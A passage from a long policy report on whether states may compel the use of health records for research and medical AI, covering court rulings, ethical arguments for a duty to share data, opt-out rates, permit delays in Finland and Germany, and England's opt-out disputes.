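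| **Coded records still need protection as personal data** | Yes | Yes, where other details can identify someone | The claimant says so |
| **Independent supervision** | Missing, but the court only issued a warning | Cannot replace clear rules | The claimant wants a body with a veto |
| **A way to refuse** | Required, with exceptions | Already in the law, extended to a daughter's own interest | Interim relief for two people |
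| **Consent beforehand** | Not required for health research | Not decided | Not part of the claim |

The requirement for clear statutory rules has the firmest support. It applies to the legislature as much as to the database, because a parliament that must name the recipients and purposes has to defend them in public. The German law and the European regulation both largely meet this requirement. The Icelandic court would probably still have asked how either law protects patients who can be identified by a rare illness even without their names.

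The courts also agree that pseudonymisation lessens an intrusion without ending it. Governments often defend these databases by saying that the records no longer carry names. That defence can help show that the intrusion is proportionate, as it did in Taiwan, but under both judgments patients can still have grounds to object.

The cases differ on whose interests count in the right to refuse. Taiwan's court considered each insured person's interest in their own file, while Iceland's recognised that one person's file can expose another. The European regulation covers genetic data but gives relatives no express right to refuse on this basis. The Icelandic reasoning is hard to extend to AI, because a model trained on strangers' records can also reveal something about a person, and no court could let everyone withdraw everyone else's data. The reasoning works only where the link between people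 is as specific as that between parent and child.

None of the rulings approves compulsory access for a company that wants to train a commercial model. The Taiwanese court upheld research by public and academic bodies and found that purpose especially important, but it still expected an independent body to examine each application strictly. A German company has to meet a much lower standard if it only needs to pass a plausibility check. The European regulation falls between the two, because the authority must check that the data are necessary and proportionate but need not assess how important the research is. A court that followed the Taiwanese reasoning would have to decide whether a product sold at full price serves an especially important public interest, and would probably want more information about the product than a permit application must contain.

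The remedies also differed. In Taiwan the insurer could keep supplying records for three years while the legislature worked on a law, and people who objected had to wait. In Iceland the judgment kept one man's records out of the database and left the state to decide what to do about a law that no longer gave everyone else enough protection.

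## Whether people have a duty to let their health data be used

Taiwan's Constitutional Court allowed health research on insurance records without prior consent, but required a way for people to opt out. The ruling is about what a state may do, and leaves open whether a patient who opts out is doing anything wrong. *Do people have an ethical obligation to share their health information?* describes two views of taking part in research. One is that it is praiseworthy but optional, and the other, more common in recent years, is that it is an obligation. If people have a duty to share their data, a law that compels them to do so takes little that they had a right to keep.

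### Easy rescue

Porsdam Mann, Savulescu and Sahakian (2016), in *Facilitating the ethical use of health data for the benefit of society*, start from an example by the philosopher Peter Singer. Someone who walks past a shallow pond where a child is drowning ought to wade in, because muddy clothes are a trivial price for a life. They extend the principle to groups. If everyone could easily give a few millilitres of blood and this would end a shortage, everyone ought to do so. The argument for health records runs:

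1. If an action costs a person little and helps others greatly, the person ought to do it.
2. Letting researchers use one's records costs little.
3. The research helps others greatly.

So people ought to let researchers use their records.

The evidence that sharing health data carries little risk is a rough estimate. American healthcare providers lost control of about 68,735 records a year, which put each person's yearly risk at 0.02 percent, compared with 0.7 percent for injury on the road. Few of those breaches involved research, and only some harmed anyone. But the figure leaves out companies that manage records for hospitals, and including them raises it to about 0.33 percent. Porsdam Mann and colleagues exclude these companies because they do no research and would have lost the records anyway. That is reasonable for a study run inside a hospital, but less so for a mandate that copies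 everyone's records into a new national database.

*In Defence of informed consent for health record research* (Ploug 2020) disputes all three premises. Ploug says the first is not about rescue, because rescue means preventing harm. Nobody has a duty to buy an inflatable unicorn for a child at a pond, however cheap the toy and however delighted the child would be. This objection weakens the argument only slightly, since most medical research aims to prevent harm.

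Ploug's second objection is that the benefit is uncertain and that there are other ways to help. A study may confirm what doctors already know, or lead to a drug that few can afford, whereas giving to famine relief or donating blood prevents harm more reliably. He concludes that people have only an imperfect duty, meaning that they must help others but may choose how. This would be convincing if the choices competed with each other, as gifts to famine relief and a hospice compete for the same money. But a person who lets researchers use her records can still give to both. The objection therefore depends on how much of a burden sharing is.

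Ploug argues against a duty to share health data because the harms go beyond stolen data. In the studies he cites, 12 to 15 percent of patients worry enough about privacy to withhold information from health staff, which can lead to the wrong treatment. Research can also stigmatise people even if no data leaks. He cites a study that found that people with a body mass index between 30 and 40 cost society about €1,400 a year more than average, a result that could feed prejudice against them.

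Consent protects people poorly against this second kind of harm. An obese patient who withholds her record will face the same prejudice if the study goes ahead with other people's records. Ploug hopes that informed participants would press researchers to change such projects, but they could do that without a right to withhold their data. Stigma is a better reason to have a review body refuse or redesign a study than to ask each patient for consent. Consent makes more sense for fears about one's own record, because the patient knows best how exposure would harm her.

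Müller (2022), in *Is there a civic duty to support medical AI development*, applies the dispute to AI. He points out that people who share records do not rescue anyone themselves. A doctor does that later, perhaps with the help of a model trained on the records. But blood donors also give before the accident, and their blood still helps to save someone. His stronger point is that a low probability of harm does not show how bad the harm would be. An employer who learns that a worker has HIV can do far more damage than one who learns about a sprained ankle.

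Müller would accept a duty only for projects that make re-identification improbable, take no unnecessary data, cannot easily be used to discriminate and will probably benefit everyone regardless of income. He thinks very few AI projects qualify. Porsdam Mann and colleagues make an exception for rare diseases and sensitive subjects, where they would normally ask for consent, but they suspect that the vast majority of studies carry only minimal risk. The memorisation tests described earlier suggest that Porsdam Mann and colleagues are closer to the truth about models trained on coded records, while Müller is closer to it about models trained on doctors' notes.

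### Fairness

The second argument starts from a debt:

1. Patients today benefit from what earlier patients contributed to medical knowledge.
2. People who benefit from a common effort should do their share.
3. Letting researchers use one's records is part of that share.

So people ought to let researchers use their records.

Ballantyne and Schaefer (2018), in *Consent and the ethical duty to participate in health data research*, list fairness among three possible grounds for a duty, and defend it against the objection that medicine benefits people too unequally for the duty to bind everyone. They reply that nearly everyone gains from clean water, sanitation and vaccines, and that people serve on juries even if the courts have done little for them. Patients who receive more care also generate more records, so contributions roughly match benefits. Müller calls this a trickle-down theory, but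 that criticism is unfair because clean water and vaccination reached people through public programmes. The examples, however, support a duty only towards research whose results reach everyone.

A second objection is that people already pay their share in tax. Ballantyne and Schaefer answer that research needs information about patients as well as money. They are right, but this shows only that researchers need records from enough people, not that everyone must supply one. Defenders of the duty can reply that anyone who leaves this to others is a free rider, a charge that *Ethical issues raised by artificial intelligence and big data in population health* finds in the literature. The charge fits someone who wants the benefits but can't be bothered to contribute better than it fits someone who fears exposure more than most people do, because the same contribution is a greater burden for that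 person.

Many people who accept the principle of fairness still oppose donating data. In a patient survey reported in *Secondary research use of personal medical data*, 90 percent of supporters of data donation agreed that patients who benefit from research should contribute to it, as did 80 percent of opponents. Asked whether every citizen, ill or not, has a duty to help improve research, 83 percent of supporters agreed, but only 56 percent of opponents did.

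### Solidarity

Prainsack and Buyx (2016), in *Thinking ethical and regulatory frameworks in medicine from the perspective of solidarity*, define solidarity as a commitment, which people act on, to carry costs in order to help others whom they see as like themselves in some relevant way. It can exist between individuals, as a common practice in a group, or in law. Public health insurance is an example in law, since healthy people pay for the ill. Prainsack and Buyx do not argue for compulsion. They want to make data use in the public interest easier through broad consent and independent oversight. But a government could build a case for compulsion on their idea:

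1. Members of a publicly funded health system already carry one another's costs, and the law requires them to.
2. Letting researchers use one's records in the public interest is a cost of the same kind.
3. A society may write an established practice of mutual support into law.

So the law may require people to let their records be used.

Ploug's reply to comparisons with tax applies to the second premise. Ploug argues that a tax payment reveals nothing about the taxpayer and cannot be traced to one project. A health record describes a particular person and goes directly into particular research, so that person is more closely tied to the outcome. Müller adds that a state can repay misused money but cannot take back a leaked diagnosis.

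Prainsack and Buyx propose a partial remedy, a harm mitigation fund that could help people harmed by the use of their own or other people's data, even when nobody had broken a rule. The fund would spread the burden, as insurance does, but it could not undo the disclosure of a diagnosis.

The third premise depends on what people already do. Prainsack and Buyx observe that solidarity in law has often grown out of informal practice. In Britain, most people know little or nothing about what the NHS does with their data, so there is hardly an established practice of sharing records that a law could confirm. Careful public information could change that, but until then a mandate would create the practice it is supposed to express.

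### Three models

The arguments lead to different conclusions for different models. Suppose a university trains a model on national hospital records to predict heart failure and gives it to every hospital for free. A company trains a similar model and sells it to the health service that supplied the records. A third developer uses doctors' notes to improve a general-purpose model, which might help medicine among many other things.

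| | University model, free to hospitals | Company's model, sold back | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Easy rescue** | Works for most patients, but "costs little" fails for those whom a rare illness identifies | "Helps others greatly" holds, but the price uses up part of the benefit | "Helps others greatly" fails, and "costs little" is doubtful for notes |
| **Fairness** | Works | "Part of that share" fails unless the public gets something back | "Part of that share" fails, since most uses lie outside medicine |
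| **Solidarity** | Works if people know about the practice and broadly support it | "A cost of the same kind" is doubtful, since part of the gain is private | "A cost of the same kind" fails without a clear public interest |

Price matters because a health service has a limited budget. If the company's model prevents hospital admissions worth €10 million a year and the company charges €9 million, patients still avoid hospital, but the service has only €1 million more to spend on everyone else. But the rescue argument still partly holds, because those patients would rather have an expensive model than none.

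Fairness is harder to satisfy, because patients have already paid for the company's earlier products and would now also supply the data for its next one. Ballantyne and Schaefer defend an enforceable duty, but only if nobody patents or commercialises results obtained without consent. They would therefore not allow compulsion here, where the data would go to the kind of company that the European regulation admits.

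The developer of the general-purpose model might answer that even a small chance of an enormous medical benefit justifies a small burden on each patient. But the same reasoning would create a duty to hand over private letters, or anything else that might improve a model. Porsdam Mann and colleagues avoid this by weakening the duty as the benefit becomes less likely, and by denying data access to research unlikely to have significant medical value. The developer could still ask for volunteers, or apply with a narrower medical project.

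### Sharing the profits

The company could answer the objection that it takes without giving back by returning some of the benefit. In *Patient data for commercial companies?*, Winkler, Jungkunz and colleagues doubt that individual patients have a claim to the profits, because patients make almost no extra effort and their records are only a first step in a long development process. Since publicly paid staff create the records, Winkler and colleagues treat the records as a public resource that should produce public benefit. Müller would reply that the information still comes from patients' bodies. Even on that view, individual payments would be trivial. If a company sold its model for €12 million a year, made a profit of €4 million and shared a tenth of that among ten million patients, each would get four cents.

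The money would do more good if it were pooled, as under Taiwan's rule on payments into its insurance fund. In ICT&Health's *'My data' over 'our data.' Why do we need data solidarity?* (2025), Prainsack suggests licence fees or levies that would go into public funds, or joint development with public institutions in return for lower prices. She also criticises the European Health Data Space for providing little on how companies should share their gains. A discount may be worth more than a share of the profit. In the example above, a 20 percent price cut would save the health service €2.4 million a year, six times the profit share, and a company couldn't reduce that saving by reporting a smaller profit.

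Profit-sharing answers the fairness objection well but does little to answer the others. It does not make a leak less harmful or an uncertain medical benefit more likely. *Data solidarity* (Prainsack, El-Sayed and colleagues, 2022) accordingly asks companies to share profits from low-risk uses with little public value, but proposes banning high-risk uses outright, even if a company offers to share its profits.

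It is also unclear how many objectors a payment would satisfy. Winkler and colleagues cite a German study in which 97 percent would support academic research with their data but only 17 percent would support commercial research. Other German studies found a smaller gap. Winkler and colleagues also cite a British survey in which 44 percent of those unwilling to share data with companies had earlier agreed that companies should do research that would otherwise not happen. These people may care most about whether the research needs a company, which a regulator could check before granting access.

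### From a duty to a law

Ballantyne and Schaefer accept that people have a duty to take part in research, but say that this alone does not necessarily justify compulsion. People ought to keep their promises to friends, for example, but courts do not enforce those promises. Countries differ even on easy rescues, such as saving a drowning child, which France and Austria require by law and others leave to conscience.

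Few people who believe in a duty to take part in research would force anyone into a drug trial, but Ballantyne and Schaefer would enforce the duty for health records. They argue that research on records involves no physical intervention, barely affects the course of a person's life and carries risks that good security can keep low. They limit the proposal to records from public health care and want a statute, public debate, penalties for researchers who breach privacy and a searchable register of approved studies.

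Compulsion must also be necessary. If 95 percent of patients contribute willingly, the case for compelling the rest depends on how much their absence distorts the results, which is an empirical question. Ploug is right that such distortion cannot create a duty to contribute, but supporters of compulsion need it only to show that volunteers are not enough to fulfil a duty that already exists. He also reasonably asks them to show that the distortion is common and harms patients in practice.

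A state may also be able to justify using health records without consent even if no individual has a duty to supply them. Taiwan's court weighed the public interest against the intrusion, and its reasoning did not depend on whether people who refuse are selfish. A government that relies on public interest can accept that patients who object do nothing wrong, but it then has to prove the benefit of each kind of use, whereas a general duty to contribute might seem to cover them all.

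### What an opt-out concedes

An opt-out might be a concession to conscience, or it might show that lawmakers think the duty is weak. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan, whose account Ploug uses, thinks a state may require national service if people can choose a kind other than the military, so an objector still has to serve. The European opt-out requires neither a reason nor a substitute, so it frees people who are indifferent as well as those who object on grounds of conscience. This fits Ploug's view that people should help others but may decide how.

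A third explanation is that governments may offer an opt-out to protect public trust. Ballantyne and Schaefer consider the loss of that trust the most serious obstacle to their own proposal. A government could believe in the duty and still offer an opt-out because the trust lost by forcing unwilling people to share their records would outweigh the value of those records. An opt-out therefore shows doubts about enforcing the duty, but not necessarily about the duty itself.

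Some rules follow no principle. Germans cannot object to research on their billing records, but according to *The Impact of Trust and the Role of the Opt-Out Mechanism*, they can keep the data in their electronic patient record out of research, including commercial research. The same diagnosis may appear in both. The most likely reason for the difference is that parliament created the two schemes in separate laws.

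Taiwan's Act treats people's silence as agreement, which would be unnecessary if they had a duty to let their data be used. *How to Elucidate Consent-Free Research Use of Medical Data* describes a 2020 report to the German health ministry that proposed using records without consent unless people opted out, and called this "data donation". But donors decide to give, and a government that uses the term avoids having to argue openly that people owe their data.

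People who object to sharing health data on grounds of conscience often object to what the data will be used for. In *Religious Perspectives on Precision Medicine in Singapore*, religious representatives saw sharing data as a form of charity but opposed private profit from it. A Taoist representative supported research towards cures but rejected commercial use. A single opt-out covering all uses would not let people permit one and refuse the other.

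Giving patients a separate choice for each model would fit the arguments better. There is a good case for including people's records by default in the university's model. The case for the company's model depends on the price and on what the public gets back, so patients should at least be able to refuse commercial use while allowing other uses. None of the three arguments supports taking doctors' notes for the general-purpose model, and its developer should have to ask patients first.

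## Whether mandated access speeds up useful medical AI

The easy-rescue argument assumes that research on people's records helps others greatly. Supporters of mandates add that compulsory access brings this help sooner. The European Observatory on Health Systems and Policies' *The European Health Data Space moves European competitiveness from myth to market* presents the EU system as a foundation for innovation in health care, AI and the life sciences for decades to come. For that to happen, a mandate must give researchers more records than they would otherwise get, without long delays. Those records must then lead to better models, and doctors must use the models in ways that help patients.

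### How many people stay in

In *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures* (2023), de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues reviewed 15 studies of how many people let researchers use their routine medical records. In the 13 studies that used only an opt-in, 84 percent of 72,418 people agreed. In the two that used an opt-out, 95.6 and 96.8 percent stayed in. At these rates, switching from an opt-in to an opt-out would add only about 12 people in every 100.

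The opt-in average covers rates from 19 to 99 percent, and the rate depends heavily on how researchers ask. Three large studies account for more than four-fifths of the people, and in all three, staff asked during a hospital visit or a telephone interview. Where researchers wrote to people instead, 56.5 percent agreed. Only one study tested both opt-in and opt-out. Researchers in South Australia randomly divided 1,129 mothers into two groups and wrote to them about linking their children's vaccination and hospital records. In the opt-in group 21 percent agreed, and in the opt-out group 4 percent objected.

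A hospital that asks every new patient for consent at the reception desk can include nearly as many patients as it would with an opt-out. One of the large studies did this, and 92 percent agreed. But asking at the desk doesn't work for records that already exist. Marta's hospital would have to write to her about her pregnancy in the 1990s, and other patients from that decade have moved or died. A mandate adds the most records when the data are old or come from many institutions.

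Most of these studies measured consent to a review of records for a particular piece of medical research. None measured consent to training a company's AI model, which far fewer people support, so consent rates for that purpose could be lower under both opt-in and opt-out systems.

### Who goes missing

Who leaves a dataset matters as well as how many leave. In the South Australian trial, mothers with a university education were more than three times as likely to opt in as those who had left school by about 16. A Dutch study of patients taking an epilepsy drug found that those who also took antidepressants were about twice as likely to withhold consent.

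The clearest example in the review is a breast cancer registry in New Zealand, where doctors asked patients for consent at their first hospital visit. About 10 percent of the 9,244 patients with invasive cancer did not consent. Cancer had spread to other parts of the body in 13 percent of patients who did not consent, compared with 3 percent of those who did. If these percentages hold for the invasive cases, a registry that relied on consent would lose a tenth of its patients but about a third of those with the most advanced disease. A model trained on the rest would overestimate survival. Many of the missing patients may never have objected, because the group also includes people to whom nobody offered a form, and a doctor may reasonably decide not to discuss a research registry with someone who is dying.

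The evidence on opt-outs is more reassuring but much thinner. In South Australia, mothers who opted out did not differ detectably in education or income from those who stayed. An American study found that people who refused were more often over 60 but no less healthy. But only 25 mothers refused in the first study and about 79 patients in the second, too few to detect anything but large differences. Neither study took place during a public row over data. People who opt out because they distrust a technology company may differ from those who stay in ways that people who refused a vaccine study in 2009 did not.

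### When five percent opt out

An invented example shows why it matters who opts out as well as how many people do. In a country of 1,000,000 people, 10,000, or 1 percent, have a certain condition, and 50,000 people opt out. If those who opt out are a cross-section of the country, 500 of them have the condition. If the condition carries a stigma that makes people who have it more likely to opt out, the number could be 2,000.

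| | Nobody opts out | Opt-outs spread evenly | Patients opt out more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Records** | 1,000,000 | 950,000 | 950,000 |
| **Cases** | 10,000 | 9,500 | 8,000 |
| **Measured rate** | 1.00% | 1.00% | 0.84% |
| **Margin of error (percentage points)** | ±0.0195 | ±0.0200 | ±0.0184 |

If refusals are evenly spread, the measured rate is still right. The margin of error depends on the square root of the number of records, so going from 1,000,000 records to 950,000 widens it by about 2.6 percent, which is too little to matter to a health ministry.

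In the last column, a fifth of the patients have left the dataset, compared with fewer than a twentieth of everyone else. The measured rate is 0.16 points too low, about eight times the margin of error. Adding records from a second country where patients behave the same way would narrow the margin without reducing the error. The margin is also slightly smaller than before, because it shrinks when the condition appears rarer, so researchers can't tell from the dataset that a fifth of the patients are missing.

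A model trained on these data would estimate risks that are about a sixth too low on average. Engineers can correct this if they know the true rate, by counting each remaining patient as 1.25 patients. The European regulation lets member states give public health bodies access to opted-out records, and such a body could supply that rate. But the correction assumes that the 2,000 missing patients resemble the 8,000 who stayed. If they have a more severe form of the illness, as in New Zealand, the data contain too few cases of that form for the model to learn it.

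The drug industry's worry about distorted data is therefore sound for stigmatised and rare conditions, but much weaker for common ones. Forbidding all refusals is a drastic remedy for such an uneven problem, and it may also distort the data if patients with a stigmatised illness stop telling their doctors about it. An opt-in is worse for research than an opt-out. If only 21 percent of people joined, as in the South Australian trial, the margin of error would more than double even if they were perfectly representative of the population. For a disease that affects 50 people in the country, researchers would have data on about ten.

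### Waiting for a permit in Finland

Finland tried a system similar to the EU's before the EU did. Its Secondary Use Act of 2019 created Findata, an authority that grants permits when researchers want data from several public bodies or from private clinics. Each hospital kept the power to decide on requests that involved only its own records. The law also set detailed rules on documents and fees, and required researchers to work in audited secure environments.

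*Quantify leads with most Findata permits issued in 2024* (2025), a post by Quantify Research, a health data analysis company that received five of the permits, reports Findata's figures for 2024. Findata made 340 decisions, with a median time of 82 days. The European regulation allows three months for a permit, so Findata roughly met that standard. But 183 of the decisions were amendments to existing permits, and if the median includes them, new applicants probably waited longer. The median also excludes the time taken to extract and deliver the data.

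Researchers think that the law slowed them down. *European health regulations reduce registry-based research* (Brück, Sanmark and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2021 survey of 430 doctors, in which 79 percent said that getting permits had become more complex, 64 percent said that costs had risen, and some 42 percent said that such problems had kept them from starting a study. The complaints continued after Findata had had time to become established. *Suomalaisen rekisteritutkimuksen lupaprosesseihin liittyvät käytänteet, haasteet ja kehittämistarpeet tutkijoiden näkökulmasta* (Koivula, Sirniö and Maisalmi, 2026) reports a survey of 153 researchers who had worked with Finnish registers. A third found the permit process very difficult, almost half found it somewhat difficult, and 6 percent found it smooth. More than half of the medical researchers said that a permit or ethics process had stopped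 a study. Researchers with a grievance had more reason to answer, so the true shares reporting problems are probably lower, but even allowing for that, a system that only 6 percent found smooth is not working well.

Brück and colleagues also estimated the loss by extending the trend in permits at four university hospitals from before the law, which predicted 587 new permits for 2023. The hospitals granted 234, and Findata granted about 78 more that the researchers counted towards the same hospitals. The total was 275 permits, or 46.9 percent, below the prediction.

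That figure is probably too high. Each Findata permit covered 2.2 to 2.6 university hospitals on average, and the researchers account for this in their chart of yearly totals but not in their calculation of the shortfall. Counting each permit once for every hospital it covers reduces the shortfall to between 26 and 31 percent. The number of permits is also a rough measure of research, since one large study may replace three small ones. The pandemic began just as the new system did, and the researchers had no comparison country to help separate the two effects. But they found that permits for other kinds of medical research did not fall at the same time, which is the best evidence that the law was responsible. Even a fall of about a quarter is a poor result for a law meant to make data easier to use.

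Finland's experience does not show that a duty to share data slows research, because Finnish hospitals already gave researchers easy access to good registers. The new law could add little access, so researchers mostly noticed the new paperwork. In a country where hospitals routinely refuse requests, the same law might speed research up. The effect of the European system will depend on how easily researchers in each country could already get data, and it could well slow research in the Nordic countries while speeding it up elsewhere.

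### Finland's retreat from a single authority

In late November 2025 Finland's parliament changed the law. Its social affairs and health committee (Sosiaali- ja terveysvaliokunta) concluded in *Valiokunnan mietintö StVM 15/2025 vp* (2025) that the central model had proved inflexible. Since 1 May 2026, researchers who want data from several public bodies have been able to apply either to Findata or to each body separately. Findata expects to lose about 30 percent of its fee income, which suggests that many will apply to the bodies directly.

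Companies had told the legislature that they preferred the central route, while the regional authorities that run public hospitals wanted the decentralised one. A company without contacts in Finnish hospitals gains from a single office, whereas a university researcher may only need to ask a colleague. Costs add to this difference because, according to Brück and colleagues, researchers could once do this kind of study on a very small budget and now need solid funding. A central system may therefore speed up companies while slowing universities, even though the public trusts universities with its data more than it trusts companies.

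The reform also changes who checks the results. Dittmar & Indrenius' *The reform of the Finnish Act on the Secondary Use*, a law firm's summary, explains that researchers are now responsible for ensuring that what they take out of the secure environment is anonymous, though they can ask Findata for help. This will save time on tables and averages. But it also leaves researchers to test whether their own trained models leak patients' records, and a hurried team has little reason to try to extract records from its own model.

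Finland will have to adapt its system again by March 2029, when European rules require a health data access body to decide on permits. The European role for trusted data holders will keep some of the Finnish flexibility. No secure environment outside Finland has met the Finnish requirements, which has kept Finnish data out of international projects. The committee expects common European standards to remove that obstacle.

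### A trial run in four countries

A pilot project for the European Health Data Space shows how long access takes when a study crosses borders. *User journeys in cross-European secondary use of health data* (Forster, Garcia Alvarez and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to predict heart disease and stroke from national registers in Denmark, Finland, France and Norway. Hungary was to take part but withdrew while it reorganised its health data system.

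When the project began in 2022, researchers could expect to wait about six months for a permit and another six for the data. Some teams got their data only after 18 months, which left them less than six months for the analysis. Under the European regulation, the company in the earlier example would wait between eight and 14 months for data from its 12 hospitals. The typical wait would therefore hardly change, but the regulation could shorten the longest waits if authorities meet their deadlines. Those deadlines do not include the months applicants spend rewriting an application.

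The teams also got less data than they asked for. In France they requested records on the whole population and received a random sample of 12 million people. Norwegian officials made them give up exact dates and use broader diagnosis codes, because the details could have identified patients. Both decisions protect people and are easy to defend, but they mean that users may see only part of a database that covers everyone. A sample of 12 million is ample for a model of heart disease, though it may contain too few patients to train one for a rare illness, where completeness matters most.

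### Six years to open a German database

Germany's parliament ordered insurers to share billing data in 2019, and they began doing so in October 2022. In July 2025, Gerst (2025) reported in *Mit mehr Daten zu mehr Wissen* that the federal agency was working under great pressure to start accepting applications that summer. Outside researchers could not apply to use the records until October 2025, three years after the state began receiving them. The lawsuit against the database does not seem to have caused the wait, because the data centre itself was not ready in early 2023.

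Heise online's *Health Research Data Center starts work* reports that researchers from science and industry can now apply to the centre for data. A handout from the centre, FDZ Gesundheit (2026), explains that staff check whether each project serves a purpose the law allows and whether the data are suitable and necessary for it. The handout also confirms that the centre prioritises some applications.

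Some German researchers fear that a central system will slow them down. Claims-data specialists have long been able to get data from individual insurers, by agreement and with official approval, so a central database saves them time only if it is faster than the insurers. Finland's experience gives them good reason to worry. But a single insurer's data don't cover what happens to patients after they switch to another, and newcomers without a partner among the insurers may now get data for the first time. The government could avoid most of the conflict by keeping both routes open, as Finland has done since May.

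### Volunteers or whole populations

More records usually make a better model. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025) reports this finding and builds on the same kind of scaling research that guided the growth of language models. Each doubling of the data typically improves predictions by less than the one before.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the avoidable part of a model's error shrinks in proportion to N^(−0.1), where N is the number of patients. If 5 percent of people leave at random, the avoidable error grows by about 0.5 percent (0.95^(−0.1) ≈ 1.005). If only 21 percent of people join, it grows by about 17 percent. An opt-out increases error very little through lost volume, so the case against it has to rest on how the people who leave differ from those who stay.

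Three recent models learned from very different groups of people.

| Model | Training data | How the developers got the records |
|---|---|---|
| **Delphi-2M** | About 400,000 members of UK Biobank | With each person's consent |
| **A Taiwanese-American model** | Over 3 million people in Taiwan's insurance database, and 2 million American patients | In Taiwan, from compulsory insurance, without consent |
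| **A model trained on the TriNetX network** | Part of a pool of about 75 million patients, mostly American | From a commercial network of health records, in de-identified form |

Delphi-2M, which was trained on data from under half a million people who had consented, estimates a person's future risk of more than 1,000 diseases from their medical history. Its developers tested it on the records of 1.9 million Danes without changing its parameters, and its predictions were only slightly less accurate than in the country where it was trained. This is strong evidence against the claim that useful medical AI needs mandatory data sharing.

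The same test also shows that whole-population records are useful for checking how a model performs on people unlike a study's volunteers. UK Biobank's volunteers are healthier and better off than the average Briton, and they joined in middle age, so their data could not provide that check. The Danish registers could, because they cover the population without asking each person. Volunteer studies also depend on such records to track illness. *Simulating clinical interventions with a generative multimodal model of human physiology* (2026) tested the HealthFormer model on UK Biobank members and used their hospital and death records to identify who had fallen ill. HealthFormer beat a forecast based on age, sex and body mass index for 27 of 30 outcomes. Its largest gain was for chronic lung disease, although a forecast that ignores smoking is easy to beat for that disease. Mandated access may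 therefore do more for testing models than for training them, and testing needs fewer people's records and leaves no trace of them in the parameters.

The Taiwanese-American model comes closest to a test of compulsory data. *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025) describes how the developers used 1.4 billion visits to predict cancers, strokes and heart disease a year ahead. They obtained the records through a Taiwanese medical school, and patients could not opt out. Compulsion made the records complete, but they run from 1996 to 2013, so a model published in 2025 learned from care that was at least 12 years old and did not cover any newer drugs. The developers also compared people who developed a disease with others of the same age and sex who did not. This shows whether the model can tell the groups apart, but not how often its warnings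 would be correct in an ordinary clinic, where most patients will not develop the disease.

*Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* (2026) describes the third model. Its developers set aside about half of the TriNetX patients for testing and also tested the model on 6,739 Stanford patients. The TriNetX pool is larger than Taiwan's population and slightly larger than Germany's insurance database, and it grew without a mandate. American law lets hospitals share de-identified records without asking patients, so such a network can grow large through commercial agreements. Critics can cite this as proof that mandates are unnecessary, but American patients in such a pool may have less control than European patients, who can at least opt out. Commercial networks also cover only the hospitals that choose to join, so they may miss people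 who use other clinics or none.

The three models differ in design, data and tests, so their scores cannot show which source of records is best. A fair comparison would train the same design once on volunteers' records and once on a whole population's, then test both on the same patients. England's Foresight project, now paused, could have supplied the whole-population model. Until someone runs such a comparison, the evidence supports only the modest claim that whole-population records should help most with rare diseases and with groups that seldom volunteer.

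### What else holds models back

Even when records arrive complete and on time, engineers still have to make sense of them. Forster and colleagues found that national data catalogues often said too little about quality, so researchers had to ask the institutions directly. In two of the four countries, their checks found problems that required extracting the data again. Doctors in different countries also use the same diagnosis codes differently, and the teams needed local experts to distinguish national coding habits from mistakes. A mandate obliges a hospital to hand over the records it has, so a model trained on them will learn from any careless coding they contain.

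Limited computing power was another obstacle. The data could not leave the secure environments, so the teams had to work on the machines inside, which were too weak for some of the machine learning. They asked for more capacity, but the process was long and unclear, so they trained on a fraction of the data despite the legal fight for complete records. An independent reviewer then had to approve most exports, which caused further delay. Governments could fix much of this with more funding, and a data-sharing mandate does little for AI if they don't also pay for the computers.

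Then someone has to show that the model helps patients, which usually takes a clinical trial. The Finnish law was meant to promote research on old records, but it was unclear how its rules applied to clinical research. The parliamentary committee found that this had made trials substantially harder to run and had halted data collection in many large cohort studies for a long time. Parliament exempted clinical research from the Act starting in January 2026.

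ICT&health's *Finnish success formula for secure data sharing in healthcare* describes a team at the research institute VTT that used Findata to develop a way of recognising strokes quickly and is working on systems to identify patients at risk of heart disease. This example shows that researchers can build useful tools under such a law, but not that they built them sooner than they would have under the old one, or that fewer people have died of strokes.

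Even a proven model helps patients only if doctors act on its warnings. In an invented example, the company that wants to predict heart failure has a model that flags 65 percent of the 1,000 patients who will go into hospital next year. Doctors act on half of the warnings, and treatment then prevents one admission in five, so 65 admissions are prevented (1,000 × 0.65 × 0.5 × 0.2). If a mandate brought enough data to raise the share flagged to 70 percent, 70 admissions would be prevented. If the company kept its old model but hospitals organised their work so that doctors acted on 60 percent of the warnings, the number would be 78. For a disease that no model can yet detect, more data would help more than better-organised hospitals, because without data there would be no warnings to act on.

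## When people refuse: opt-outs and protests

A mandate brings in more records only if patients and doctors tolerate it. England is the best place to study what happens when they don't, because it has had four large disputes over health records since 2014 and its national opt-out shows how many people refused.

### care.data and the refusals it left behind

NHS England suspended care.data in February 2014, and the government abandoned it in 2016 without building the database. More than a million people opted out, according to Pulse, a magazine for general practitioners.

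NHS Digital's *Care Information Choices* defines two ways patients could refuse. A type 1 opt-out stops a practice from sharing a patient's records for anything except her own care. A type 2 opt-out stopped the national data body from passing on the records it held. In May 2018 the national data opt-out replaced type 2, while type 1 remained.

People who had opted out did not opt back in after care.data ended. Tazare, Henderson and colleagues (2024), in *NHS national data opt-outs*, found that opt-out rates already differed sharply between areas in 2017, and that the pattern stayed much the same through the next dispute.

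### Six weeks in 2021

On 12 May 2021 the government launched General Practice Data for Planning and Research, a plan to collect the coded records of GP patients across England in one pseudonymised database. Patients who objected had until 23 June to opt out. Critics complained that the government had not been open about the plan, and campaigners urged people to use the national data opt-out. Between the end of May and the end of June, 1,339,862 people opted out. The government moved the deadline and then shelved the plan.

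| Date | Share of patients opted out | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| **End of May 2021** | 2.77% | The plan was under three weeks old |
| **End of June 2021** | 4.97% | The first deadline had just passed |
| **1 November 2021** | 5.39% | The government had shelved the plan |
| **November 2024** | 5.40% | The 2021 plan was still dormant |
| **End of May 2026** | 5.6% | The Palantir dispute was growing |

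The 2021 rates come from Tazare and colleagues, who used NHS statistics, and the 2024 rate comes from NHS England's *National Data Opt-Out*. The rate hardly moved in the three years after November 2021. Most people who opted out over a database that was never created have apparently not opted back in, so their records are missing from other research.

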